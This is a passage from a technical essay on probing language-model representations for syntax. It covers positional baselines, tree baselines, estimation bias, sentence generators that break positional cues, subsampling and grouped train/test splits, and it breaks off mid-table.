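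The scoring method matters just as much. Many probes choose the word with the highest output in each sentence, as in the main-auxiliary experiment by Lin and colleagues. A position-only baseline can do the same by ranking positions and choosing the noun whose position ranks highest. The ranking "word 2, then word 5, then word 3, then the rest" selects the correct noun in all four templates. In template 3 the nouns are at words 3 and 6, so the baseline picks word 3. In template 4 they are at words 3, 5 and 8, so it picks word 5.

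A classifier that uses only position is 80% accurate when it judges each noun separately and 100% accurate when it can compare the nouns in a sentence. A baseline that ranks the nouns in a sentence scores only 75% if it learns from nouns one at a time, because it estimates a one in two chance that word 3 is the subject and a one in three chance for word 5, and so gets template 4 wrong. It can reach 100% if its training compares nouns within a sentence.

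With several cues and combinations to choose from, some baseline may come out ahead by luck. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, deal with this in a neighbouring field, where the task is to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt went wrong. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67% to 96% of cases, largely because of how the labels were written. They choose the best positional rule on a random half of the data, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits. They then report a method's lift,

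$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the accuracy of the method and $A_{\text{pos}}$ that of the best positional rule. They add an interval from resampling the data and a significance test against the same rule.

On the four templates, a probe that classifies nouns with 95% accuracy has a lead of 35 points over the majority class but a lift of only 5 points over position with length. A small lift doesn't show that the probe relies on position, because a probe that detects subjects by structure would get most of the same nouns right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a baseline of this kind can show that a cue is available but not whether a model relies on it. Conditional probing addresses the overlap between position and structure more directly by measuring what a representation adds to a baseline.

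### Baselines for trees

A structural probe predicts links between words, so its baseline has to produce a tree. The simplest baseline links each word to the next. Diego-Simón and colleagues do nearly the same by setting the distance between words $i$ and $j$ to $|i-j|$ plus a small random number.

In "the dog chased the cat", the dependency tree has four links. The baseline recovers the links between "the" and "dog", "dog" and "chased", and "the" and "cat", but misses the one between "chased" and "cat". Template 2 has seven links, and the baseline recovers only the three that join a noun to its "the". This count uses Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that links "near" to "house" and "house" to "dog".

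Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, ran the neighbour baseline on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus of English. The baseline recovered 48.9% of the links, compared with 82.5% for their probe on the best layer of BERT-large. They note that any model that encodes word positions should be able to match the baseline, so a score of 48.9% requires no knowledge of syntax.

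Their trees follow an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, which links "near" to "dog" and "house" to "near". Under that scheme, the baseline recovers four of the seven links in template 2 and 14 of 23 (61%) across all four templates. A score of 80% would therefore be less impressive on these generated sentences than on newspaper text.

A much stronger baseline for generated sentences stores one tree for each sentence length. Templates 1 and 3 each have a unique length, so the baseline recovers all their links. If it uses template 2's tree for every eight-word sentence, it recovers all seven links in template 2 and four of the seven in template 4, because a link counts as correct if it joins the right positions. In total, it recovers 20 of 23 links, or 87%, without any information about the words.

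A breakdown by type of link is more useful than the total. The neighbour baseline recovers all ten links between a noun and its "the", three of the four between a subject and its verb, and none of the four between a verb and its object. Good results on "the" are therefore no evidence of syntax. Linking neighbours cannot produce good results on objects, but the rule "link the verb to the word two places later" could, because it works in every template.

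Natural text shows a similar pattern. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored structural probes separately for 42 types of link. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For BERT-base, three quantities together accounted for 74% of the variation between types: the average distance between the linked words on a logarithmic scale, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the words that the links depend on. An average score therefore reflects how many short links a corpus contains. This doesn't prove that the probes use distance as a cue, because the models may represent long links less well.

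### When the audit gives the wrong answer

A high baseline score proves that a cue exists, but a dataset can also contain cues when the score is low. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence of the pairs in SNLI, chosen so that only the two words together identified the label. A classifier could do no better than chance if it saw one sentence, but could be perfect if it saw both. They also found a weaker cue of this kind in the original dataset. A classifier that saw only the second sentence improved from 70.1% to 74.6% accuracy when they also gave it the last noun of the first sentence. It then solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require reading both sentences.

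The choice of classifier also affects how large the confound appears. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. The probes were right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 83.3% for a baseline that saw only which words occurred and 86.0% for one that used short word sequences. The stronger baseline reduced the probes' lead from 10.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Similarly, in a corpus where the subject is always word 3, a positional baseline that can learn only that earlier words are more likely to be the subject would understate the confound.

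Small samples cause the opposite error. In a small corpus, some positions will occur mostly with one label by chance, and mutual information counts these accidents as real. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives the size of the underlying error. If one estimates entropy directly from observed frequencies, the estimate is on average too low by about

$$\frac{K-1}{2N},$$

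where $K$ is the number of possible values and $N$ the number of observations. This is in natural units, which have to be divided by 0.693 to get bits. Mutual information equals $H(\text{label}) + H(\text{cue}) - H(\text{label}, \text{cue})$. The last term has the most possible values and so the largest underestimate, and subtracting it makes the result too high.

For a yes-or-no label and an uninformative cue with 40 values, the mutual information estimate is inflated by about $39/(2N)$ nats, where $N$ is the number of nouns. With 200 nouns that is 0.14 bits, which could pass for a modest confound. With 10,000 nouns it is 0.003 bits. A simple check is to shuffle the labels at random and recalculate the mutual information, since whatever remains is an artefact of the sample. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) instead estimates the error by drawing new samples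 from the observed frequencies and comparing their entropy with that of the original data.

These formulas assume independent observations, but generated sentences often aren't independent. A thousand sentences from each of the four templates contain 10,000 nouns but only ten distinct noun slots. If those templates make up the whole corpus, the dependence doesn't matter, because the researcher can calculate the mutual information exactly from the templates. If they are a sample from a larger grammar, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 10,000, and the researcher should resample whole templates.

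Combinations of cues soon have too many values for a lookup table. A small classifier can then replace the table, and its average loss in bits on new sentences can replace $H(\text{label} \mid \text{cue})$. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) use a measure of this kind, the amount of information a particular family of models can extract from an input. They applied it to altered inputs and found artefacts in widely used benchmarks. Testing on new sentences guards against the inflation, but the result again depends on how capable the classifier is.

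### Words and tokens

Language models assign positions to tokens, which don't always match the words a grammar produces. In "the dog chased the cat", the verb is the third token, but replacing "dog" with a noun that the model splits into three tokens makes it the fifth. Measurements based on word position and token position can give different results.

Variation in token counts may make absolute position harder for the probe to use than an audit of word positions suggests. It can also create a cue that the audit misses. If the grammar draws subjects from a list of rarer nouns, subjects will tend to have more tokens than objects, which shifts the token positions of later words. It makes sense to run the baselines on both word and token positions and report the higher score.

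How a probe represents a word split into several tokens also matters. Researchers usually average the tokens' vectors, which mixes several positions. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses only the first token, which has a single position. In a model with a causal mask, that token's vector contains no information about the rest of the word. Researchers also differ in how they match tokens to words. Vigneaux and colleagues match them character by character, while Diego-Simón and colleagues drop sentences in which they cannot find a match. Dropping sentences can change how often each position occurs with each label, so the audit should come after this step.

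### An audit of edge-probing datasets

Audits of probing data can reveal serious problems even in standard datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels one or two spans of text using their representations. The tasks included identifying parts of speech, names and dependency links.

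The artefact they found came from repetition rather than position. Many test items also occurred in the training data, so a probe could memorise their labels. Test items that had appeared in training with only one label, which a lookup table can label, made up 97% of the part-of-speech data from the Penn Treebank and 62% of its data for classifying dependency links, but only 3% of a dataset on relations between nouns.

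They then removed these items and compared probes on BERT with probes on a copy with random weights. For parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 83% on the trained model and from about 66% to 25% on the random one. The repeated items had hidden much of the difference between the two models. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random models lost more accuracy than the trained ones.

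The exception most relevant to syntax was predicting whether two words are linked at all. After the same filtering to remove repeats from the Penn Treebank data, a linear probe scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the random copy. The audit had no positional baseline to test whether word order explained the similar scores.

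## Generating sentences in which position does not give the answer

If an audit shows that position predicts the labels, the researcher can change the generator so that words with different labels appear in the same positions. This usually takes several changes, because each one removes some positional cues and leaves others.

Single-template corpora are still in use. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained probes on models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to identify the subject, verb and object of sentences like "the actor will see the chef". Every sentence came from one template, filled from 77 occupations and five verbs, so the subject was always word 2 and the object always word 6. They were studying how a vector combines several pieces of content, so it matters little for their purpose whether a slot is "subject" or "word 2". They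 chose a fixed structure deliberately and leave variable structure to future work.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses several schemes to describe how a model's vector encodes a sentence. One assigns each word a role based on its position counted from both ends, and another uses the word's path through the dependency tree. The two schemes are interchangeable within a single template, so researchers who want to distinguish them need more varied sentences.

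### What each change removes

Suppose the probe has to find the agent of "chased", the one doing the chasing, and the generator so far produces only "the dog chased the cat".

| Change | Example | Cue it breaks | Cue it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | yesterday the dog chased the cat | Absolute position | Order among nouns |
| Filler | the dog quickly chased the cat | Distance to the verb | Order among nouns |
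| Embedded clause | the dog that followed the bird chased the cat | "Pick the last noun before the verb" | "Pick the first noun" |
| Swapped arguments | the cat chased the dog | Which nouns tend to be agents | Every positional cue |
| Another word order | the cat was chased by the dog | Order among nouns | Words that mark the passive |
| Matched subsampling | keep as many agents as patients at each position | The matched cue | Any cue left unmatched |

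A prefix has to vary in length, since adding "yesterday" to every sentence only moves the agent from word 2 to word 3. It also has to vary more than one might expect. If prefixes of 0, 1, and so on up to $K-1$ words are equally common, agents occupy words 2 to $K+1$ and patients, the ones being chased, occupy words 5 to $K+4$. For $K \geq 3$, the best rule that uses position alone labels nouns with an accuracy of

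$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{2K}.$$

With prefixes of up to two words ($K = 3$) this is still 100%, because the two ranges don't overlap. With prefixes of up to nine words it is 65%. Sentence length would still reveal the length of the prefix, so the generator also has to add words at the end to keep the total length constant.

Fillers have similar limits. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) used them in a negation task in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. Their probe received a single vector for a sentence with two verbs and had to decide whether a given verb was negated. They inserted strings of adverbs of varying length, as in "not actually helping", so that the negated verb did not always come right after "not". They tested four sequence models, which read a sentence in order, and accuracy was still about 97% or higher on three of them. Ettinger and colleagues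 suspect that these models link the negation to the next verb, however far away it is. Fillers don't remove this cue, because the negated verb is still the first verb after "not".

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, measured how shifting positions can affect small networks trained from scratch, though they didn't use probes. The networks translated generated English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only objects, which come late in the sentence. In one part of the test, these phrases modified subjects, and a small Transformer got none of those sentences right.

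Wu and colleagues then moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences that contained such a phrase, which raised accuracy to 18.6%. When they also inserted one to three "um"s into 5% of these sentences, accuracy reached 20.5%. Neither change added an example of a modified subject, so some of the original failure came from the positions in the training data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate position, because fronted objects are also a new construction for the network to learn. They also produce odd English, such as "The box in the tent Emma was um um lended".

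### Agent and patient

The passive is the most useful reordering in English because it reverses the two nouns but keeps their roles. Suppose a probe has to label each noun as agent or patient. In a corpus of active sentences, position always determines the label. If we add an equal number of passives, the noun at word 2 is an agent half the time and a patient half the time, but a noun at word 5 is always the patient of an active sentence and a noun at word 7 is always the agent of a passive one. A position-only baseline therefore labels half of the nouns at word 2 and all of the later nouns correctly, for an accuracy of 75%.

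Padding the active to seven words makes the positions match:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | the | dog | then | quickly | chased | the | cat |
| Passive | the | cat | was | chased | by | the | dog |

The two nouns are now at words 2 and 7 in both voices, and position alone identifies the agent 50% of the time. But the padding has also moved the verb. The agent is always three words from "chased" and the patient always two, so distance to the verb identifies the agent 100% of the time.

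Padding with different words solves this. In "the dog was chasing only the cat", the nouns are at words 2 and 7, the auxiliary is at word 3 and the main verb is at word 4, exactly as in the passive. The accuracy of each cue changes as follows, with equal numbers of actives and passives in the last three rows:

| Corpus | Position | Position with length | Order among nouns | Distance to the main verb |
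|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actives only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actives and passives | 75% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Actives padded with "then quickly", and passives | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Actives of the form "was chasing only", and passives | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The generator also has to use every noun equally often in each role. Otherwise a probe could learn that dogs chase and cats flee.

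### When a neighbouring word is a shortcut

Neighbouring words still reveal the label in all four corpora. In the third corpus, a noun followed by "then" is an agent and a noun followed by "was" is a patient. The word two places before the last noun is "by" if that noun is an agent and "chased" if it is a patient. In the fourth corpus, "was" follows the first noun in both voices, but "chasing" or "chased" still shows the role of the first noun, and "by" or "only" shows the role of the second.

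A probe can use "then" as a shortcut for identifying active sentences because the designer added the word only to those. English also allows "the cat was then chased by the dog", so using the same adverbs in both voices is an easy way to remove the cue.

"Was" and "by" are different because they are part of the English passive. Readers need them, along with the form of the verb, to tell who chased whom, so a probe that responds to them may be responding to the structure. They can still act as shortcuts in a corpus where they have no other use. The rule "the noun after 'by' is the agent" fails on "the cat was chased by the river" when the river is where the chase happened, and "the noun before 'was' is the patient" fails on "the dog was chasing the cat", where the dog is the agent. I would count such a word as part of the structure only if the corpus also includes sentences in which it has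 another function.

Removing these cues altogether isn't an option. The role of a noun depends on order and voice together:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | agent | patient |
| Second noun | patient | agent |

Neither order nor voice alone predicts the role, but together they determine it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use the same pattern, called exclusive or (XOR), to show a general problem. If researchers balance a dataset only for single features, combinations of features can still predict the labels. If they balance it for every combination, there is nothing left to learn. Balancing the table above for the combination of order and voice would mean labelling half the sentences wrongly.

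With this pattern, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cells right if the vector stored only order and voice, as two separate features. Higher accuracy means that the vector holds something more, which could be the role itself or, as in Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, just neighbouring words such as "by".

### Using more constructions

The more constructions a corpus contains, the less of it any rule based on a few words covers. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that for simple actives and passives, the positions of the nouns and the presence of "by" are enough to tell whether two sentences have the same meaning. They therefore built a set of sentences with 12 structures, including "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to". They wrote each structure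 in two versions with opposite roles and filled each version with 50 choices of words, which gave 1,200 sentences.

A linear classifier was trained to use one vector per sentence to detect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. Its accuracy on structures left out of training was mostly below 60% (chance was 50%) for BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon. In the best layer, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were left out, so an experiment with only one split could have supported almost any conclusion. The models did contain some information about the roles, since the attention weights of one part of BERT gave 79% accuracy. Denning and colleagues also allow that tokens they didn't examine may encode the roles.

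Ettinger and colleagues mixed actives, passives and relative clauses, as in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". Using vectors from the four sequence models, a probe predicted whether a noun came before a verb with 86% to 93% accuracy, but it predicted whether the noun was the verb's agent with only 50% to 64% accuracy. The vectors held a lot of information about word order, but in this corpus it helped little in finding agents. To check whether word choice gave away the agent, they ran the agent task on averaged word vectors, which contain no information about order, and got 51% accuracy.

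Scores on current models can be much higher. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on 2,400 sentences, using four types of construction. The sentences came in families of four, in which the same noun appeared once in each combination of role (agent or patient) and order (first or second noun). This balances noun order but not necessarily exact word position, because the constructions differ in length. A linear probe on the sentence's last token identified the role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy for noun pairs it had been trained on.

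For a new noun pair, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing set-up. Whatever the cause, balancing order did not ensure that the probe found a general direction for "agent".

English has few other ways to reorder a sentence while keeping the roles the same. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) explains that languages with fairly free word order, such as Czech, tend to mark grammatical relations through word forms. A Czech corpus could therefore put the object first without switching to the passive.

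Researchers can also invent a language. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, converted parsed English sentences into versions with other word orders and with case endings. Networks trained on these versions predicted verb agreement more easily when nouns had case endings, whatever the word order. Invented languages suit networks trained from scratch. If a probe failed on an invented language in a model trained on ordinary English, the failure would be hard to interpret because the model had never seen that language.

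### Swapped and scrambled sentences

Swapping the subject and object keeps the words of a sentence and reverses their roles. This stops a probe from working out the roles from the words alone, as most readers could by guessing who chopped what from "chef", "chopped" and "onion". It doesn't remove any positional cue, because the new subject moves into the old subject's place.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) ran a well-known experiment of this kind in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. They took 864 subjects and 864 objects of transitive verbs from hand-annotated English text. The text came from the English Web Treebank and the GUM collection, according to a short version of the paper, *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*. For each layer of BERT and GPT-2, they trained a small network with 64 hidden units to tell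 subjects from objects. They trained another on the word embeddings, before the model adds position or context, to predict a noun's role from the word alone. Nouns are prototypical if their actual role matches this prediction and non-prototypical otherwise.

On prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate from the lowest layer upward. On non-prototypical nouns, such as the subject "onion" in "the onion made the chef cry", probes on the early layers mostly predicted the word's usual role, and accuracy became high only around the middle of the model. Prototypical nouns are far more common, so an average over all nouns would have hidden this difference.

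The second experiment automatically swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". It used only pairs of full nouns that had the same number and were not part of a compound or a longer name. In the higher layers, the probes, still trained on ordinary sentences, classified the same noun with high accuracy as an object in the original and as a subject in the swapped version. The words were identical, so only their order could account for the difference.

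That result could come from a crude positional rule, since English subjects tend to come early. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained and tested new probes on sentences with the words shuffled so that none moved more than two places, which kept early nouns near the start. The probes still did well on prototypical nouns but were close to chance on non-prototypical ones. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

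This shows that being roughly early or late in the sentence isn't enough to produce the original result, but it doesn't rule out more exact cues. Moving words by up to two places also breaks the linear rule "the noun just before the verb", and it can reverse the two nouns in a short clause. The shuffled text is unlike anything the models were trained on, so their representations of it may have been worse.

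General position may not be as harmless in a generated corpus as it was in the shuffled treebank sentences. There, a probe could use word meaning instead of position, because meaning gave the right answer for most of the training nouns. If a generator uses each noun equally often as subject and object, word meaning no longer helps, and the probe may rely more on position.

Swapping also produces strange sentences. A random sample from the study includes "A hand raises her girl" and a sentence about inches that become "a few plants tall". Swapping still has an advantage over substituting random or nonsense words, because the swapped words belong to the same topic. Ettinger and colleagues avoided most of the strangeness by using only nouns for people and verbs that make sense with any of those nouns in either role, so that "the lawyer helped the student" and its reverse are equally plausible.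 This limited their vocabulary to 14 nouns and verbs.

### Balancing by subsampling

When the sentences already exist, researchers can discard some of them until position no longer predicts the label. Discarding data can itself lower a probe's accuracy, so researchers need to control for that effect.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) provide a good model for this in *Fresh in Memory*, which addresses a different confound. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on one set of invented names and then on another. Probes could distinguish the two sets of names from the model's representations. To test whether the probes relied on simple properties such as vector length, they chose six such properties and divided each into 5 to 75 bins. In every combination of bins, they kept equal numbers of examples from the two sets.

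They then compared probes trained on the balanced subset, a random subset of the same size and the full data, using the same test set. The random subset helped separate the effect of balancing from that of having fewer examples. Balancing lowered accuracy more than random selection did at only two of the last ten token positions.

For position, the bins can be word positions, or combinations of position and sentence length. The test set should keep the original link between position and label, so that relying on position helps a probe. A clear gap in accuracy between probes trained on the random and balanced subsets then suggests that position was contributing to the score. If there is no gap, a probe can reach the same accuracy from the representation without using position, although the probe trained on the full data may still have used it.

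The amount of data lost can be severe. Take 9,000 sentences like "the dog chased the cat" and 1,000 like "the cat was chased by the dog", which contain 20,000 nouns:

| Position | Agents | Patients | Nouns kept after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Word 5 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Word 7 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Only a tenth of the nouns remain, and sentence length is now a confound. It predicts the label perfectly because every remaining agent comes from an active sentence and every remaining patient from a passive one. Matching on both position and length would leave no nouns. If the generator had padded the active sentences to seven words, matching would have kept 4,000 nouns, with agents and patients equally common in each voice. In the four-template corpus, matching on both position and length would keep a fifth of the nouns.

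The matching rule also affects how many nouns remain. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines a stricter procedure that cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. If one position has 5,000 agents and 5,000 patients and another has 5,000 agents and 50 patients, this procedure leaves 200 nouns. Matching the number of agents and patients within each position leaves 10,100 and makes position just as uninformative about role.

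Randomising positions during generation avoids the loss when the content can go in any position. Enouen and Galhotra, for example, shuffled objects across the places in their lists. Grammatical roles in English can't move so freely. Until the generator has a second construction, such as the passive, agents and patients share no positions, so their positions can't be balanced.

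## Deciding what to hold out of the training set

Even a balanced corpus can give a misleading score if the training and test sentences are too alike. Researchers usually split a corpus at random, for example with 80% of the sentences for training and 20% for testing. When the sentences are generated from rules, a random split leaves the two sets very similar.

Suppose that each derivation tree yields ten sentences, which differ only in their words. A test sentence then has nine siblings, each with a 20% chance of also being in the test set. The chance that none of the nine is in the training set is

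$$0.2^9 \approx 0.0000005,$$

or about 5 in 10 million. With 20,000 test sentences, we would expect about 0.01 of them to come from a tree that the probe had not met in training. Even with only two sentences per tree, four out of five test sentences would have their sibling in the training set.

Siblings, the sentences generated from the same tree, have the same labels at the same positions. If a probe can identify the tree from a sentence's length and function words, it can predict the subject's position from the siblings it was trained on. We would therefore expect a probe that had learned one position per tree to score highly on a random split.

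Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, found the same problem in systems that translate English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The standard splits kept each question in either the training set or the test set, but the same query could appear in both with different names in it. One of their datasets had 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries once they replaced the names with placeholders. They built a baseline that picks a query from the training data and fills in its slots. It can never produce a new kind of query, yet it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. They proposed keeping all questions that share a query on the same side of the split, which makes this baseline fail completely.

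### What each unit excludes

A researcher can hold out other units than whole queries or trees. Each excludes some shortcuts and leaves others:

| Held out of training | Shortcut excluded | Shortcut left |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Memorising each word's label | Every positional cue |
| Templates | Recalling the answer's place in that template | Rules that work across templates, such as "pick the first noun" |
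| Derivation trees | Recalling the answer's place in that tree | Recalling it from a nearly identical tree |
| Sentence lengths | Storing a position for each length | Absolute position, order among nouns |
| Positions | Looking up each position's label | Order among nouns, distance to the verb |
| Distances | "Pick the noun one word before the verb" | Order among nouns |
| Whole phenomena | Cues found in only one construction | Cues that several constructions share, such as length |

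Holding out words is the most common precaution, but it does nothing about position. It still matters for other reasons. In the experiment by Dawlah and colleagues, a probe for agents fell well below chance on a new pair of nouns. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes a way to measure how much a probe memorises. The method splits the training sentences randomly into two halves, trains the probe on one, and compares its accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other. These two groups of words are comparable, whereas the words missing from an ordinary training set are mostly rare.

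The paper applied this to part-of-speech probes on a Czech-to-English translation model. With 50 training sentences, a linear probe on the model's contextual representations was 3.3 percentage points more accurate on the words it had seen, and with 30,000 sentences the difference vanished. On word embeddings, which contain no context, the differences were 24.1 and 5.4 points. The paper used this indirect measure because test sentences in natural text inevitably share many words with the training sentences. A researcher using a generator can avoid this overlap by giving it separate lists of nouns and verbs for the two sets.

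Holding out topics changes the vocabulary in a similar way. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, trained probes on arguments about some topics, such as gun control, and tested them on others. Compared with a split in which all topics appeared in both the training and test sets, the average score over eight models fell by only 1.2 points for dependency relations and 0.5 for parts of speech, but by 11.0 points for whether an argument was for or against something. Holding out topics is therefore an easy test for a syntactic probe.

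Holding out templates does test for positional shortcuts, but the result depends on which template the researcher holds out. Take the four templates from the audit, and a baseline that learns from three of them whether the first, second and third nouns are usually subjects:

| Held-out template | Accuracy of order among nouns |
|---|---|
| the dog chased the cat | 100% |
| the dog near the house chased the cat | 100% |
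| yesterday the dog chased the cat | 100% |
| near the house the dog chased the cat | 33% |

Only the last split exposes the rule "pick the first noun". The average over the four splits, 83%, would hide how completely the rule fails on the last one.

Scores on real data can vary just as much. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 28 of 29 datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every dataset. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30. In ordinary cross-validation, which divides the data at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, it was about 0.01. The paper concludes that the choice of held-out dataset affected the scores more than the type of probe did. A researcher should therefore report the score for each held-out template as well as the average.

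Holding out positions or distances allows more targeted tests. For example, a probe might be trained on subjects at words 2 to 6 and tested on subjects at words 7 to 10. A lookup table of positions has no entries for the new ones, but a probe that has learned "subjects come early" may still be able to use that rule. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may also represent later words somewhat differently.

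### Making a grouped split

In a grouped split, all sentences that share some property go to the same side. The procedure for generated sentences is:

1. Save the derivation tree of every sentence when generating it.
2. Give each sentence a group key by replacing its words with their slots, so that "the dog chased the cat" becomes "Det N V Det N".
3. Put sentences made from one another into the same group, such as an original and the version with its nouns swapped.
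4. Assign whole groups to training or test, keeping the labels in similar proportions.
5. Choose the layer and the probe's settings using the training groups only.

The key in step 2 has to ignore every difference that doesn't matter to the probe. If a grammar has separate rules for singular and plural nouns, "the dog chased the cat" and "the dogs chased the cat" have different trees, but their labels are at the same positions. A split by exact tree could put one in the training set and hold out the other. Earlier template splits for text-to-SQL had a similar problem. They replaced only the values in a query with placeholders, so queries with the same structure but different column names counted as different templates. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) corrected this by replacing the column names too.

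Several recent probing studies hold out larger groups. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) groups the exam questions in one dataset by topic, so every test question comes from a topic that isn't in the training set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out all the templates that take place in a given setting, such as a company or laboratory. It also runs the Chinese and English versions separately, so the training set can't contain a translation of a test scenario.

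Step 3 matters because leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of texts, only one of which contradicted what a model had learned in training. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance, when Yen split the texts at random, and 56% when Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split. In the random split, the training set often contained a near-copy of a test text, labeled the opposite way. Generating sentences by swapping arguments also produces pairs like this.

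*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps pairs together when splitting the data because a probe could otherwise use a question's repeated text as a shortcut. It also scales the representations using averages from the training set alone, so that the scaling contains no information about the test sentences.

The researcher can check the finished split in three ways. The first is to confirm that no key occurs in both the training and test sets. The second is to retrain the position-only baselines on the new training set and score them on the new test set. If "first noun" still scores 100%, the split hasn't excluded that cue, however different the trees are. The third is to compare the probe's score on this split with its score on a random split.

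A good score on a grouped split does not rule out every kind of leakage. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect when the arithmetic in a model's context contained a planted error. The probes could still detect these errors in cross-validation that held out whole problems. But the 500 problems came from only 12 template functions, about 40 per function, so problems from the same function almost certainly occurred on both sides of the split. The result suggests that the probes weren't memorising individual problems, but it can't rule out a shortcut common to a template. As a further test, Goel and colleagues left out each of the five error types in turn.

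### When different trees share most of their parts

A grammar can produce thousands of trees that differ by a single adjective or prepositional phrase. Holding out whole trees leaves near-copies of them in the training set.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They generated 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, and recorded the rules behind each question. They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. A good test, in their view, uses familiar atoms in unfamiliar compounds. They measure the difference between the compounds in the two sets as

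$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no compounds in common.

Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, $D_C$ depends more on whether a compound appears in training than on how often it appears. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set. $D_C$ is only 0.13 if their shares in training are 99% and 1%, but 0.46 if the rarer one is missing from training.

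In a random split of Keysers and colleagues' questions, about 70% of the question patterns in the test set also occurred in training. Holding out whole patterns reduced this to zero, but $D_C$ was only 0.005 because the new patterns consisted almost entirely of familiar combinations. They therefore wrote an algorithm that adds questions one by one to the training and test sets, choosing them so that the compounds differ as much as possible between the sets while the atoms stay similar. This raised $D_C$ to about 0.7.

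They then trained three types of network to translate the questions into database queries. All three were more than 95% accurate on the random split but averaged less than 20% on the splits with the greatest divergence. The Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 17.9%. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%.

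These networks learned the task from scratch. A language model has already been trained on most English constructions, so a probe may generalize better to new combinations if the model represents subjects the same way across constructions. The test is useful for probing because it could show, for instance, whether a probe trained on relative clauses and passives separately can find the subject in a sentence with both.

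The procedure requires knowing which rules produced each example, which is easy with a generator. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extended it to questions that people wrote, by using only the structure of the target query. It found that these splits could be much harder than template splits.

Keysers and colleagues also warn against tuning a system on data that resembles the test set, since the settings would then carry information about the test. They recommend tuning on a random split or on part of the training set. For a probe, this also applies to choosing the layer.

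### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Another approach is to rank examples by difficulty, train on the easy ones and test on the hard ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, tried this with BERT and natural text from the English Web Treebank. They trained the probe, a small network with 64 hidden units, on 1,000 sentences and tested it on another 1,000. The two tasks were labelling parts of speech and dependency labelling, in which the probe receives the representations of two linked words and names the relation between them, such as subject or object.

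For dependency labelling, they ranked examples by the distance between the two words. The test set contained only words at least five places apart. They compared three training sets:

| Distances in training | Best accuracy on distances of five or more |
|---|---|
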